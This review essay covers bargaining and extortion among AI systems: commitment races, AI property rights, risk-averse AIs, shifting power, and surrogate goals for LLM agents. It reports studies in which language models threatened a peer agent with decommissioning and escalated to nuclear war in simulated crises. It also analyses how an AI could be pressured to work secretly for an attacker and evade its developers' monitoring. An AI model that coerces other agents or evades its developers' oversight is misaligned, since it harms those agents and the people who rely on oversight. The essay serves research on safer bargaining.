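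*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that it may be impossible to prove much about a large neural network, and instead studies programs that run each other. One such program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. The 5% chance prevents two of these programs from simulating each other forever, and the chain ends after 20 runs on average. A player who always defects against this program gets −1.9 on average, worse than the −1 from cooperating.

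People may find it hard to tell from reading such programs whether they will cooperate. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) shows that some programs that look likely to defect against each other will cooperate, and that others that look likely to cooperate will defect.

Partial information can also help programs cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues tested programs that played the Prisoner's Dilemma with only limited information about each other. With more information, more cooperation could last in equilibrium, and more emerged when successful programs spread through a population. The researchers treat this as a possible danger, because AI agents that are supposed to check each other might cooperate against the people relying on them.

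Reading an agent's program is useful only if the agent runs that program. Clifton gives the example of two robots that choose by pressing buttons, where a robot could display code that presses the cooperate button and then press the other one. A smart contract, which is code that runs on a blockchain, solves this problem for payments, but it can't make a factory ship parts. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) describes how such contracts can hold deposits and pay them out according to what other people do.

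### Code that makes threats believable

Visible code can also make threats believable. Suppose Bob could safely ignore Alice's one-shot threat. Alice then puts $600 into a smart contract that destroys the money if Bob refuses to pay and she doesn't press the button. If Bob refuses, she ends up with $9,500 if she presses it and $9,400 if she backs down. Bob can read the contract, so he has to take the threat seriously. If he pays, Alice gets her $600 back.

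The same theorem covers cooperation and extortion. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any possible set of payoffs in which each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the others do. Alice can guarantee herself $10,000 by leaving the button alone. Bob can't guarantee himself anything, because Alice can destroy his money whatever he does. If they play through programs, there are equilibria in which Bob pays nothing, $1,000, or $9,900, and the theorem doesn't determine which will occur.

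Who can read whose code may decide the matter, since the side that is easier to predict can have the advantage:

| Who can read whose program | Who benefits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Bob | Alice can't show that she is committed to her threat |
| Only Bob can read Alice's | Alice | She can show her commitment but can't see a commitment to refuse |
| Only Alice can read Bob's | Bob | He can show that he will refuse but can't see her commitment |
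| Each can read the other's | Unclear | Paying and refusing are both equilibria |

A buyer that could run a copy of the seller's agent before ordering could find out whether the agent would cheat. But copying adds another danger, because a threatener with the same copy could try one demand after another to find the largest that the agent would accept. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), earlier research found that costly simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also leave players worse off by making new threats possible.

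When an AI system can bind itself in code, both its promises and its threats become stronger. Binding itself this way can replace a hostage when the only doubt is how the system itself will behave, but it also removes the main weakness of one-shot extortion.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that the rush to commit first could be disastrous for AI systems that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Such a system will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will usually give in to threats it believes. It therefore does best by committing before the others do. A commitment can influence only those who learn of it before making their own, so which side counts as first depends on what each side knows.

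The danger is that two systems will make incompatible commitments before either learns about the other's. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying using different theories of fair bargaining. Suppose they must divide 100 hours of computing time, and the second system can use at most 60. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which means 62.5 hours for the first and 37.5 for the second. If the first system has committed to accepting no less than 62.5 hours and the second to no less than 50, they can't agree, although each asks only for what it considers fair.

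Collisions can happen even when both sides reason well. In Clifton's version of Chicken, a driver scores 1 for going straight while the other swerves, -1 for being the only one to swerve, and -10 for a crash. If the drivers can't see or coordinate with each other, each drives straight one time in ten in equilibrium, so they crash in one game out of a hundred.

Kokotajlo expects the problem to be worse for AI systems than for people, because people struggle to make lifelong commitments, while an AI system might only need to alter its code. A good reputation may also matter less to a system that can make one very large threat. He argues that even a system clever enough to be dangerous could still have this problem, because systems gain an advantage by committing early, before they have learned enough to choose wisely. However, he isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

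In April 2025, the online post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) argued that a system could resist the influence of others by not simulating them until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a possibly fatal flaw and claimed only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster. Safe Pareto improvements, which aim to make failed bargaining less harmful for everyone, would limit the damage from commitment races but not stop them.

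### Splitting into several agents

If wealth attracts threats, an AI system might protect itself by dividing its wealth among several agents. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares one person, Bob, with ten people who have $1,000 each. It doesn't reach a firm answer, and it notes that joining together might work better than splitting up.

Much depends on the cost of attacking each agent. Suppose again that Alice has no idea how seriously her targets will take her.

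| Arrangement | Alice's cost per attack | Her best demand | Her average gain in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with $10,000 | $500 | $4,750 | About $2,260 |
| Ten agents with $1,000 each | $500 | $250 from each | $625 |
| Ten agents with $1,000 each | $50 | $475 from each | About $2,260 |

Splitting protects Bob only if each extra target requires extra effort, and ten agents that run the same software probably have the same weaknesses.

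Joint retaliation would help. If each agent can destroy $200 of Alice's money and all ten do so when she attacks one, the attack costs her $2,500, while the most she could take from that agent is $1,000. But retaliation costs money, so each agent would prefer to leave it to the others. If the agents don't coordinate, Alice can attack them one at a time without being punished.

Alice could also threaten all ten at once, for instance by demanding $100 from each and promising to destroy everything unless they all pay. Each agent might refuse, hoping she will settle for the other nine payments, and none wants to pay and then lose its money anyway. If each pays with 90% probability, independently of the others, the chance that all ten pay is only about 35%, barely above the one-in-three chance Alice needs, assuming she returns any payments if someone refuses.

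Identical copies lose this protection because they will probably all make the same choice, so Alice in effect faces a single Bob. But their similarity may also make it easier for them to retaliate together. Splitting also gives little protection if one principal owns all ten agents and would give in to save any of them, because Alice can send her demand to the principal.

Dividing the money also weakens it as a hostage. Leibo and colleagues describe the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that owners gave to slaves for doing business. The owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. They propose a similar arrangement for AI agents, using registered capital or insurance. If a firm gives each of ten agents a fund of $2,000, it can lose no more than that through any one of them. But a buyer who deals with one agent can then claim only $2,000, which is too little to deter a seller that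 could gain $9,000 by cheating.

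## Whether having more to lose makes an AI system peaceful or easier to coerce

Dividing wealth among several agents can reduce what any one of them has to lose. Some researchers would prefer AI systems to have more to lose, because they expect a system with property and good prospects to avoid conflict. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The system owns things it values and expects to gain more while peace lasts.
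2. It would lose these things if it attacked someone and failed, and would lose the gains from peace even if it won.
3. It values what it would lose more than what it could expect to win.
4. It trusts others to leave it alone and let it keep what it has.
5. It therefore does better by not attacking.

This conclusion is about whether the system will start a conflict, not how it will respond to threats. The wealth that discourages it from attacking also gives others something to threaten. Most of this literature is about conflict between AI systems and people, and only some of it applies to conflict between two AI systems.

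### Property rights and the gains from trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems whose goals conflict with ours and that might win a war against us but wouldn't be certain to. Without any law between humans and these systems, each side can either ignore the other or attack by trying to disable it permanently.

| Your payoff | The other side attacks | The other side ignores you |
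|---|---|---|
| You attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| You ignore them | 0 | 3,000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each. Threatening to punish the AI system doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A contract not to fight doesn't help either, since no court would be left to enforce it after a war.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make ordinary contracts, such as one to design a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce these contracts because each deal is small. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack.

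| Your payoff | The other side attacks | The other side trades |
|---|---|---|
| You attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| You trade | 0 | More than 5,000 |

The game is now a stag hunt, in which each side should trade if it expects the other to trade and attack if it expects an attack. If trade is worth 5,100 in total, a side should trade only if it is at least 91% sure the other will, but if trade is worth 10,000, it needs to be only 17% sure.

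The result depends heavily on patience, which the model leaves out. Salib and Goldstein say that an impatient side would generally need more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth over 0.06% less to a side than the one before, even endless trade is worth less than 5,000 to it. A 0.06% chance that each exchange will be the last has the same effect. The model also assumes that an attacker loses all its earnings from trade. If it could keep them, past trade would not deter it from attacking, and it would stay peaceful only if it always expected another 1,667 exchanges.

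Some studies of people suggest that trade reduces conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Neither finding shows whether trade makes people easier to extort.

The rights to own property and to sue for damage are also necessary, because without them AI systems could not protect what they earned. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Portuguese inquisitors, who focused on the wealthiest Jewish merchants because they could extort them by threatening an inquisition. Property also lets courts punish an AI system by fining it or banning it from a market.

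### Threats from partners and from outsiders

Suppose a side can also threaten to attack unless it receives 1,000. If it attacked, it would gain 5,000 but lose all future trade, and the target would lose everything.

| Value of future trade to each side | Cost of attacking, for a trading partner | Loss to the target | Partner gains on average if the chance of payment is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
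| 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 83% |
| 30,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 | 96% |

When an AI system trades more with a partner, the partner risks more by carrying out a threat against it. As with two-way trade between firms, this doesn't deter outsiders, and it gives them more to threaten. Prosperity therefore protects an AI system much better from its trading partners than from outsiders.

### Peace between two AI systems

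These payoffs can also apply when both sides are AI systems. Salib and Goldstein note that two groups of people in conflict could each build an AI system loyal to the group's interests, and the systems would be in conflict too.

Courts may be more useful in a dispute between two AI systems than in one between AI systems and people. If the two systems fought, human courts might survive and could punish whichever broke a promise not to attack. The courts could do this only while they were stronger than both systems.

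The gains from trade may be less secure. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could stay useful to an AI system that outperforms them at everything. They compare this to a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and pays an accountant $300 to prepare her taxes. She could do them herself in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work. An AI system short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to work. But if electricity were scarce, the system might prefer to take the electricity people use.

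AI systems need chips and electricity. If one system were better than another at every task, it could gain more by seizing the other's chips and running copies of itself on them than by trading. Trade gives both systems a stronger reason to stay at peace when each has something the other can't copy, such as access to particular customers.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails for a system so powerful that it could win a war at almost no cost. Property could help a weaker system become that powerful, so they would forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight.

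### Making AI systems cautious about money

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before. Such a system would prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The main example uses the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars and u measures how much it values that wealth. Having nothing is worth 0. Owning the universe is worth almost exactly 1, but $500 is already worth 0.993.

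Suppose the system has $200, worth 0.865 to it on a scale where having everything is worth 1, and would lose this money if it tried to seize everything and failed. It will try only if its chance of success is above 86.5%. With $500, it needs a chance above 99.3%. A system that valued every dollar equally would risk its $500 for a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion dollars.

People could therefore buy the cautious system's cooperation cheaply, even if it doubted that they would pay. It prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of everything. If the system discounts future income by 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. A system with a risk-aversion coefficient 10,000 times smaller would need $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day.

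The proposal has two main limits. A system that was almost certain to win would still attack. A system trained to be cautious with small sums might also be less cautious when it had a chance to seize power. *Risk-Averse AIs* reports early experiments in which caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but not perfectly, to enormous stakes.

### Hard to bribe, easy to threaten

An outsider, including another AI system, would find it hard to bribe a cautious system, because such a system cares more about whether it will be paid than about how much. If it sees a 51% chance that its developers will pay it $394 and at most a 50% chance that the outsider will pay, no bribe is large enough.

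Threats work differently. Suppose a cautious system has $1,000 and someone threatens to take it all unless the system pays. The same utility function shows when the system should give in, assuming that one payment ends the threat.

| Demand | The cautious system should pay if it thinks the risk is above | A system that values every dollar equally should pay above |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.008% | 10% |
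| $500 | 0.7% | 50% |
| $750 | 8% | 75% |
| $900 | 37% | 90% |

A threat moves the cautious system more than a bribe does, because the threat puts at risk its first few hundred dollars, which it values most, and the bribe only adds dollars it hardly values. The system will give up half its wealth to avoid a 1% risk of losing everything.

The problem is worse if a threatener can leave the system worse off than having nothing. The utility function has no lower limit, and an outcome as bad as being $1,000 in debt has a value of about −22,000. The system would give up all of its $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-20,000 chance of that outcome. *Risk-Averse AIs* advises against combining this kind of caution with a goal such as maximising human welfare, because the system might take extreme measures against a tiny risk of a terrible future. Such a system would also be very easy to extort, because anyone who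 can threaten people can threaten what it values.

### Whether developers can make the stronger threat

Suppose an attacker orders a cautious system to work for the attacker secretly or lose everything. The system's developers can counter by threatening to take away its money if they catch it working for anyone else. The system has good reasons to take the developers' threat more seriously. The developers can watch it closely, and stopping its pay is easier than destroying a data centre. They may also have a record of carrying out such threats, and they might have sent the attacker's message themselves as a test.

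A system that mainly wants to avoid ruin will choose whichever option makes ruin less likely. Let *t* be the share of these messages that are tests, *m* the chance that developers catch a system that obeys a real attacker, and *e* the chance that a real attacker carries out its threat if the system refuses. If developers take everything from a system that fails a test, obeying leads to ruin with probability t + (1 − t)m. Refusing leads to ruin with probability (1 − t)e. Refusing is safer when

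t / (1 − t) + m > e.

If the attacker is a criminal with a 10% chance of carrying out the threat, and developers catch half of disloyal systems, the system should refuse even if none of the messages are tests. A powerful AI system might have a 90% chance of carrying out its threat, and might help its target hide, so that developers catch only 30% of disloyal systems. The target should then refuse only if more than 37.5% of the messages are tests.

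Most of the developers' other advantages also shrink when the attacker is a powerful AI system. If the attacker manages the servers its target runs on, it may be able to watch the target as closely as the developers do. If it controls the target's account, it can empty the account as easily as the developers can stop a payment. It could also threaten thousands of agents and quickly build its own record of carrying out its threats.

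Tests may remain useful for longer, because developers can send as many as they like. But they work only if the system can't tell them from real threats, and an attacker might prove its threat was real by first destroying something small. Developers could also promise to replace whatever the system loses if it reports a threat. This would work for money but not for anything irreplaceable. A system that stays loyal only because it fears its developers more than anyone else may change sides when someone more frightening threatens it.

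### A dominant system that taxes others

A system too strong to fear threats may still benefit from not taking everything others have. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) models a superintelligent system that doesn't care about people but wants the zinc they produce. If they can't punish it or escape, it can steal all their zinc, or it can tax them and leave them enough to make further production worthwhile. Buying the zinc would earn it less than either.

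Let S be what the system gets by stealing everything now, and s the smaller amount it can steal in each later period, once people have little reason to produce. Let T be the tax it could collect in every period, and δ the value it places on a gain in the next period relative to the same gain now. It will tax if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 30, the system will tax as long as δ is at least 0.78. Thompson expects AI systems to be patient enough because they have no natural lifespan. But a system that might lose power has less reason to wait. If it values the next period 0.95 times as much as the current one but has a 20% chance of losing control before then, its effective δ is 0.76, which is below the threshold, so it will steal everything.

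Thompson examines four situations and argues that people become worse off from each to the next.

| Situation | If the condition holds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| People can punish theft | The system trades, if punishing it costs people less than accepting the theft | It steals |
| They can't punish it but can move to a rival system | It takes a little each time, if it is patient | It steals everything once, and people move to a rival that takes less |
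| They can neither punish it nor leave | It taxes them, if it is patient | It steals everything and keeps taking what they produce |
| It has only one chance to deal with them | It pays in advance, if it is patient | People produce only enough to live on, and it ignores them |

In the last situation, people refuse to produce a surplus until the system pays, because it can't steal what doesn't exist. Thompson calls this holding future production hostage, but it is more like a strike, since no one forfeits the output by breaking a promise. The payoffs don't fully support the claim that people become steadily worse off, because if the system is patient in the last situation, people receive the full gain from trade, as they do in the first.

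Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the system nor escape it, and the system is impatient. Even if people avoid that outcome, they may live under something close to permanent extortion. A system with a lasting interest has a reason to preserve people's ability to produce, but it can still take much of what they make.

A dominant AI system might have less reason to spare weaker AI systems than to spare people. People work less if they can't keep anything, but the dominant system might retrain a weaker one to work without pay, or copy it and delete the original. Weaker AI systems may be able to move to a rival more easily than people can, but the dominant system can still use any copies they leave behind.

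### When power shifts

Two sides can both prefer peace and still fail to agree on terms that will last. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that rapid changes in the power of AI systems make this more likely. A side that is about to become weaker can't trust the other to keep today's bargain, so it may attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, share computing power worth 100 a year. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war that would permanently destroy 20% of the computing power, so each can expect 40 a year from fighting now. From next year, B's chance of winning will be 80%. A could then expect only 16 a year from fighting, and B could refuse to give it more. A will accept peace only if B gives it enough this year to make up for its smaller share later.

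| Years after the shift that A cares about | A's total from war now | A's later income under peace | What A needs this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 2 | 120 | 32 | 88 |
| 3 | 160 | 48 | 112 |

In the last row, A needs 112, but only 100 is available to share. B would promise A 40 in each later year, but it could gain 24 a year by breaking the promise. A hostage worth more than 72 to B could make the promise believable for three years, if B never became strong enough to take the hostage back. Without a hostage, A's best choice is to attack now, even though both systems fully understand the situation. A long future therefore makes A more likely to attack, whereas in Thompson's model patience encourages restraint.

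Goldstein gives historical examples of this motive. Some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from becoming relatively stronger, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. AI systems may change faster than countries, because they improve as developers train them with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may learn to improve themselves. Sudden changes are especially dangerous because the two sides have no time to adjust their bargain.

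A bargain can itself also shift power. Goldstein gives the example of the Golan Heights, high ground that would have given a decisive advantage to whichever side controlled it. An AI system that agreed to an off switch would become weaker by keeping its promise. Giving an extorter computing power creates a similar problem, because it could help the extorter make a larger demand next time. Even the peaceful trade that Salib and Goldstein recommend could shift power if AI systems used the computing time they earned to become more capable.

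Goldstein suggests limiting how quickly AI systems improve. He also recommends more trade, which gives both sides a reason to preserve peace but doesn't stop their relative power from changing.

### Missing limits on a war

If a war begins, both sides may want to limit the damage but not know where to stop. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each should therefore hold back only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will.

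Schelling argued that people agree on limits in a conflict by using focal points, obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognise. A coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons can be a focal point. Focal points usually depend on the two sides having similar things to protect. Each country in a war can spare the other's cities in the hope that its own will be spared, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

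Two AI systems might find it easier to agree on limits, since both would have data centres and stored copies of themselves. They could treat destroying the last copy of a system as off limits. But they would have no history of respecting that limit, and each might doubt that the other recognised it.

Goldstein suggests deliberately creating focal points, for example by giving AI systems their own territory. He also mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing a "price list" for attacks. For each human city, the list could name a cluster of computers that people would destroy if AI systems attacked that city.

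## How AI agents respond to threats, and how surrogate goals redirect them

The models of conflict described so far assume that an agent weighs a threat by how much harm it could do and how likely the threatener is to carry it out. Language models don't reliably do this. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) found in preliminary tests that some language models seemed inclined never to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as much as to serious ones. A pointless threat might be to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the target suspends a campaign.

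The researchers suspect that the cause is the models' training texts. People in those texts rarely make pointless threats, so when someone threatens to do something odd, the target usually has a reason to mind. An agent with this weakness can be threatened even if outsiders can't reach any of its stakes, because a threatener only has to name an action. These models date from early 2024 or before, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

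### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played opposing national leaders in 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides chose at the same time. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and the models saw them described only in words, without numbers to rank them.

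When threatened, opponents escalated more often than they complied. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices.

These results don't prove that the threats caused the escalation. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games, so an opponent that escalated after a threat might have done so anyway. Payne suggests that training may make models unable to capitulate, or that they may treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation. The game may also have contributed, because every match ended with a winner, which left little reason to accept a small loss for the sake of peace.

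King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, a summary of the same experiment, reports that almost all the games involved battlefield nuclear weapons and that three-quarters included threats of strategic nuclear attack. Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents in which the simulation replaced a model's action with a more extreme one, as it occasionally did, and only the side whose action was replaced knew this.

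Payne also found that conflict sped up when both sides had high credibility. This is some evidence against the view that believable threats keep the peace, though it fits the game of Chicken, where the drivers crash if both commit to not swerving.

The matches also suggest that a reputation restrains its holder less near a deadline, when a player may gain more by exploiting its record than by keeping it. GPT-5.2 usually held back in its four games without a deadline and lost them all, but it won six of its eight games with one. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered a large nuclear campaign on the 19th and last, which an accident turned into full nuclear war. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the two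 effects.

### Threats between AI colleagues

AI agents can make threats in ordinary office work as well as in a nuclear crisis. In *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management*, Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) gave a model a task that required a small piece of work from another agent, Atlas, which politely refused every time. The model could press Atlas again, report that the task was done, or report that it had failed. Its instructions did not tell it to apply pressure.

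The researchers rated the pressure on a nine-step scale, where the top two steps threatened Atlas's position or existence. Each of the six models had 30 conversations in each version of the experiment. In the basic version, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro made existential threats in 89 of their 120 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 made none in their first 60 conversations and one in a later repeat.

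Small changes in wording had large effects. In conversations where the models couldn't see the ladder, the four that made threats did so in 109 of 240 cases when the instructions called them peers of Atlas, and in 166 of 240 when they were called managers. An explicit instruction not to coerce reduced existential threats to zero in every model. Giving Atlas a real scheduling conflict had less effect. GPT-5.2 and Grok became somewhat milder, but Gemini and DeepSeek still escalated to existential threats. Grok and Gemini were no gentler when Atlas was a copy of themselves, so being a copy doesn't guarantee leniency.

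Some of these messages may have been warnings rather than extortion. In the scenario, Atlas would be decommissioned if it didn't perform, so a model that mentioned this might only have been describing what would happen anyway. Brazilek and colleagues also designed the situation to bring out coercion, and they measured what models wrote, not whether any model would carry out a threat. Still, a threat that takes only one more message can be worth trying even when it is unlikely to succeed.

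Atlas never gave in, so the experiment can't show whether threats between agents work. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), some agents did approve after another agent threatened them. Their messages mentioned the threats or their consequences in 71 sentences, but never as a reason to approve.

### How a surrogate goal works

Developers can tell their own agents not to make threats, but they can't control other people's agents. In 2017, Tobias Baumann proposed changing what a threatener would choose to threaten. A principal gives its agent an extra goal, called a surrogate goal, so that threateners target something whose loss doesn't hurt the principal.

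Suppose Alice tells the AI agent running Bob's business that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking the firm unless it leaves a local market. Oesterheld and colleagues use this example, but the figures that follow are illustrative. Leaving the market would cost Bob $500 and earn Alice $500, the advertisements would cost Bob $2,000, and his agent gives in to such threats 60% of the time.

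Bob now instructs his agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as seriously as a $100 campaign against him. Alice can threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent is just as likely to give in. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses nothing.

| | Alice threatens to run the advertisements | Alice threatens to burn the money |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Bob's agent gives in | 60% | 60% |
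| Alice's gain if it gives in | $500 | $500 |
| Alice's loss if it refuses | $100 | $100 |
| Bob's loss if it refuses | $2,000 | 0 |
| Alice's average gain | $260 | $260 |
| Bob's average loss | $1,100 | $300 |

The surrogate goal leaves Alice no worse off, so she has no reason to resist it. If Bob instead committed never to give in, that would hurt her, and she might respond with a commitment of her own. The surrogate goal also works whether Bob's agent gives in often or seldom, so he doesn't need to work out how strong Alice's position is. If he offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone, he would have to estimate how likely she was to threaten him and how his agent would respond.

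### Conditions for deflecting a threat

Burning the money must cost Alice about as much as the advertisements. If she had to burn $300 to have the same effect, her average gain would fall to $180 and she would go back to threatening to run the advertisements. If burning $1 were enough, she would switch, but threats would become so cheap that she would make them even with very little chance of success.

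In the table, Alice has no preference between the two threats, so she might still choose the harmful one. Bob can break the tie by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against him. But some threateners won't have heard of the surrogate goal, and the agent would refuse them more often than Bob wanted. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on this subject describes the opposite adjustment, in which the agent cares slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one, so that burning $95, say, has the same effect on it as a $100 campaign.

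Alice also has to believe that the goal is real. Bob has an incentive to fake it, because if he only pretended to mind, he could refuse every threat to burn money and lose nothing. A small discount makes up for only a little suspicion. Even if burning $50 had the same effect as a $100 campaign, Alice would prefer it only if she thought the chance of a fake was below about 6%. Otherwise, she would do better on average with the threat she knows Bob takes seriously. Surrogate goals are therefore better suited to agents whose programs others can inspect.

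Finally, the agent must act on the new goal only when someone uses burning money as a threat. Bob doesn't want it to spend his money protesting against an art installation in which somebody burns banknotes.

### Putting surrogate goals into language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe was the first experiment on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. Each scenario had an ordinary threat, a surrogate threat and a pointless threat. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an entry in its online directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the amount of money that spreading the rumours would cost.

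Before starting, the researchers had to adjust the basic instructions, because a model that refuses every threat or gives in to every threat already treats surrogate and ordinary threats alike. The new instructions made the models' answers to ordinary threats more varied and told the models to ignore pointless threats. The results therefore show whether a model can match a set pattern of answers, but not how it would respond to threats without those instructions.

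They compared four methods, using models that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus:

- A simple prompt explained the idea of surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones. It trained on 69 scenarios, and the researchers tested it on the other 32.
- A three-step method had the model check whether a message contained a surrogate threat, translate any such threat into the ordinary version, and then answer the translation.
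- A variant of the three-step method used a version of GPT-3.5 that had received extra training in translation.

In the three-step method, the model performs each step in a separate conversation. When it decides whether to give in, it sees only a threat to spread rumours, not the original threat to burn money. If it could see that the original threat was harmless, it might be more likely to refuse. The method also doesn't require the model to care about burned money. The agent as a whole, including the code that passes messages between the steps, behaves as though it cares.

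### Measuring the match

The main test compared how often a model gave in to an ordinary threat before the change with how often it gave in to the matching surrogate threat afterwards. The error was the squared difference between these two probabilities, averaged over the scenarios. If a model gave in to threats to spread rumours 60% of the time and to threats to burn money 50% of the time, the squared error would be 0.1², or 0.01. An average error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about three percentage points.

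The researchers could estimate each probability only by asking the same question 20 times, so the estimates were noisy. Two models that each had a 50% chance of giving in would show an average squared difference of 0.025 by chance, which is 25 times an error of 0.001. The researchers subtracted the expected noise, which makes the estimates correct on average but leaves some below zero, even though a true squared error can't be negative.

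To check for side effects, they wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, such as a bush fire approaching a house with cash inside. They also gave the models standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness, and asked them to agree or disagree with statements of opinion.

| | Simple prompt | Fine-tuning | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
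| Answers surrogate threats like ordinary ones | Much worse than the others | Best | Close second |
| Leaves answers to ordinary threats unchanged | Poor | Very good | Very good |
| Avoids giving in more to pointless threats | Varies by model | Generally good | Good |
| Change in behaviour when money might burn for other reasons | A little over 5% | About 9% | At most 1% to 5%, depending on the model |
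| Effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming | Large drop for some models | Little or none | Little or none |

The simple prompt's 5% figure applies when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Without that step, its behaviour changed by more than 10%. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at the standard tests, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4's scores didn't fall, but it refused far more often to give opinions on the statements.

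Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own earlier answers worked better than fine-tuning it on answers from the more powerful GPT-4. Extra training in translation made little difference overall. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on the main test and had the fewest side effects. If its first step finds no surrogate threat, the model receives the original message. The method worked less well on GPT-3.5, which refused so many translations that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

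Even a small mismatch can matter to a threatener. In the example with Alice, suppose Bob's agent gives in to threats of burning money 57% of the time instead of 60%. Alice's average gain from burning falls from $260 to $242, so she goes back to the advertisements. Bob could make the surrogate threat cheaper to draw her back to it, but he would have to let her get the same effect by burning about $58. It would be simpler to have the agent give in three percentage points more often. This would cost Bob about $15 on average, which is little compared with the $800 he saves by deflecting the threat.

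### What the experiment leaves open

The tested models are more than two years old. Newer models are probably better at following unusual instructions, which could make the simple prompt more competitive. They may also be quicker to identify a threat to burn money as harmless, which would make the prompt less reliable. Measuring the net effect would require a new experiment.

The researchers tested whether the target would respond to a surrogate threat as it should. Nobody played Alice, the threatener, so they did not test whether she would choose to make such a threat, or whether the target could convince anyone that its goal was real. The three-step method might make convincing her difficult, because an owner could quickly remove the translation step, and Alice would need some way to check that it was still there.

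The scenarios were also simple, with one threatener and one target who could only give in or refuse. A real firm facing hostile advertisements could also run favourable ones, and it's unclear what the equivalent response to someone burning money would be. A real threat can also draw in a third party, such as a supplier that the advertisements would hurt, but burning money wouldn't affect that supplier. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could instead measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

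### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a type of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off. It is "safe" if this holds however the parties would have behaved without it. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone who must choose which of two games Alice and Bob will play. Many games have several equilibria, so the person can't predict the result of either game. But the choice may still be easy if the second game is sure to turn out better for both players than the first would.

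The surrogate goal passes this test in the example with Alice. However likely Bob's agent is to refuse, Bob saves $2,000 each time it refuses a threat and Alice carries it out. Alice loses nothing, and gains slightly if Bob gives her a discount.

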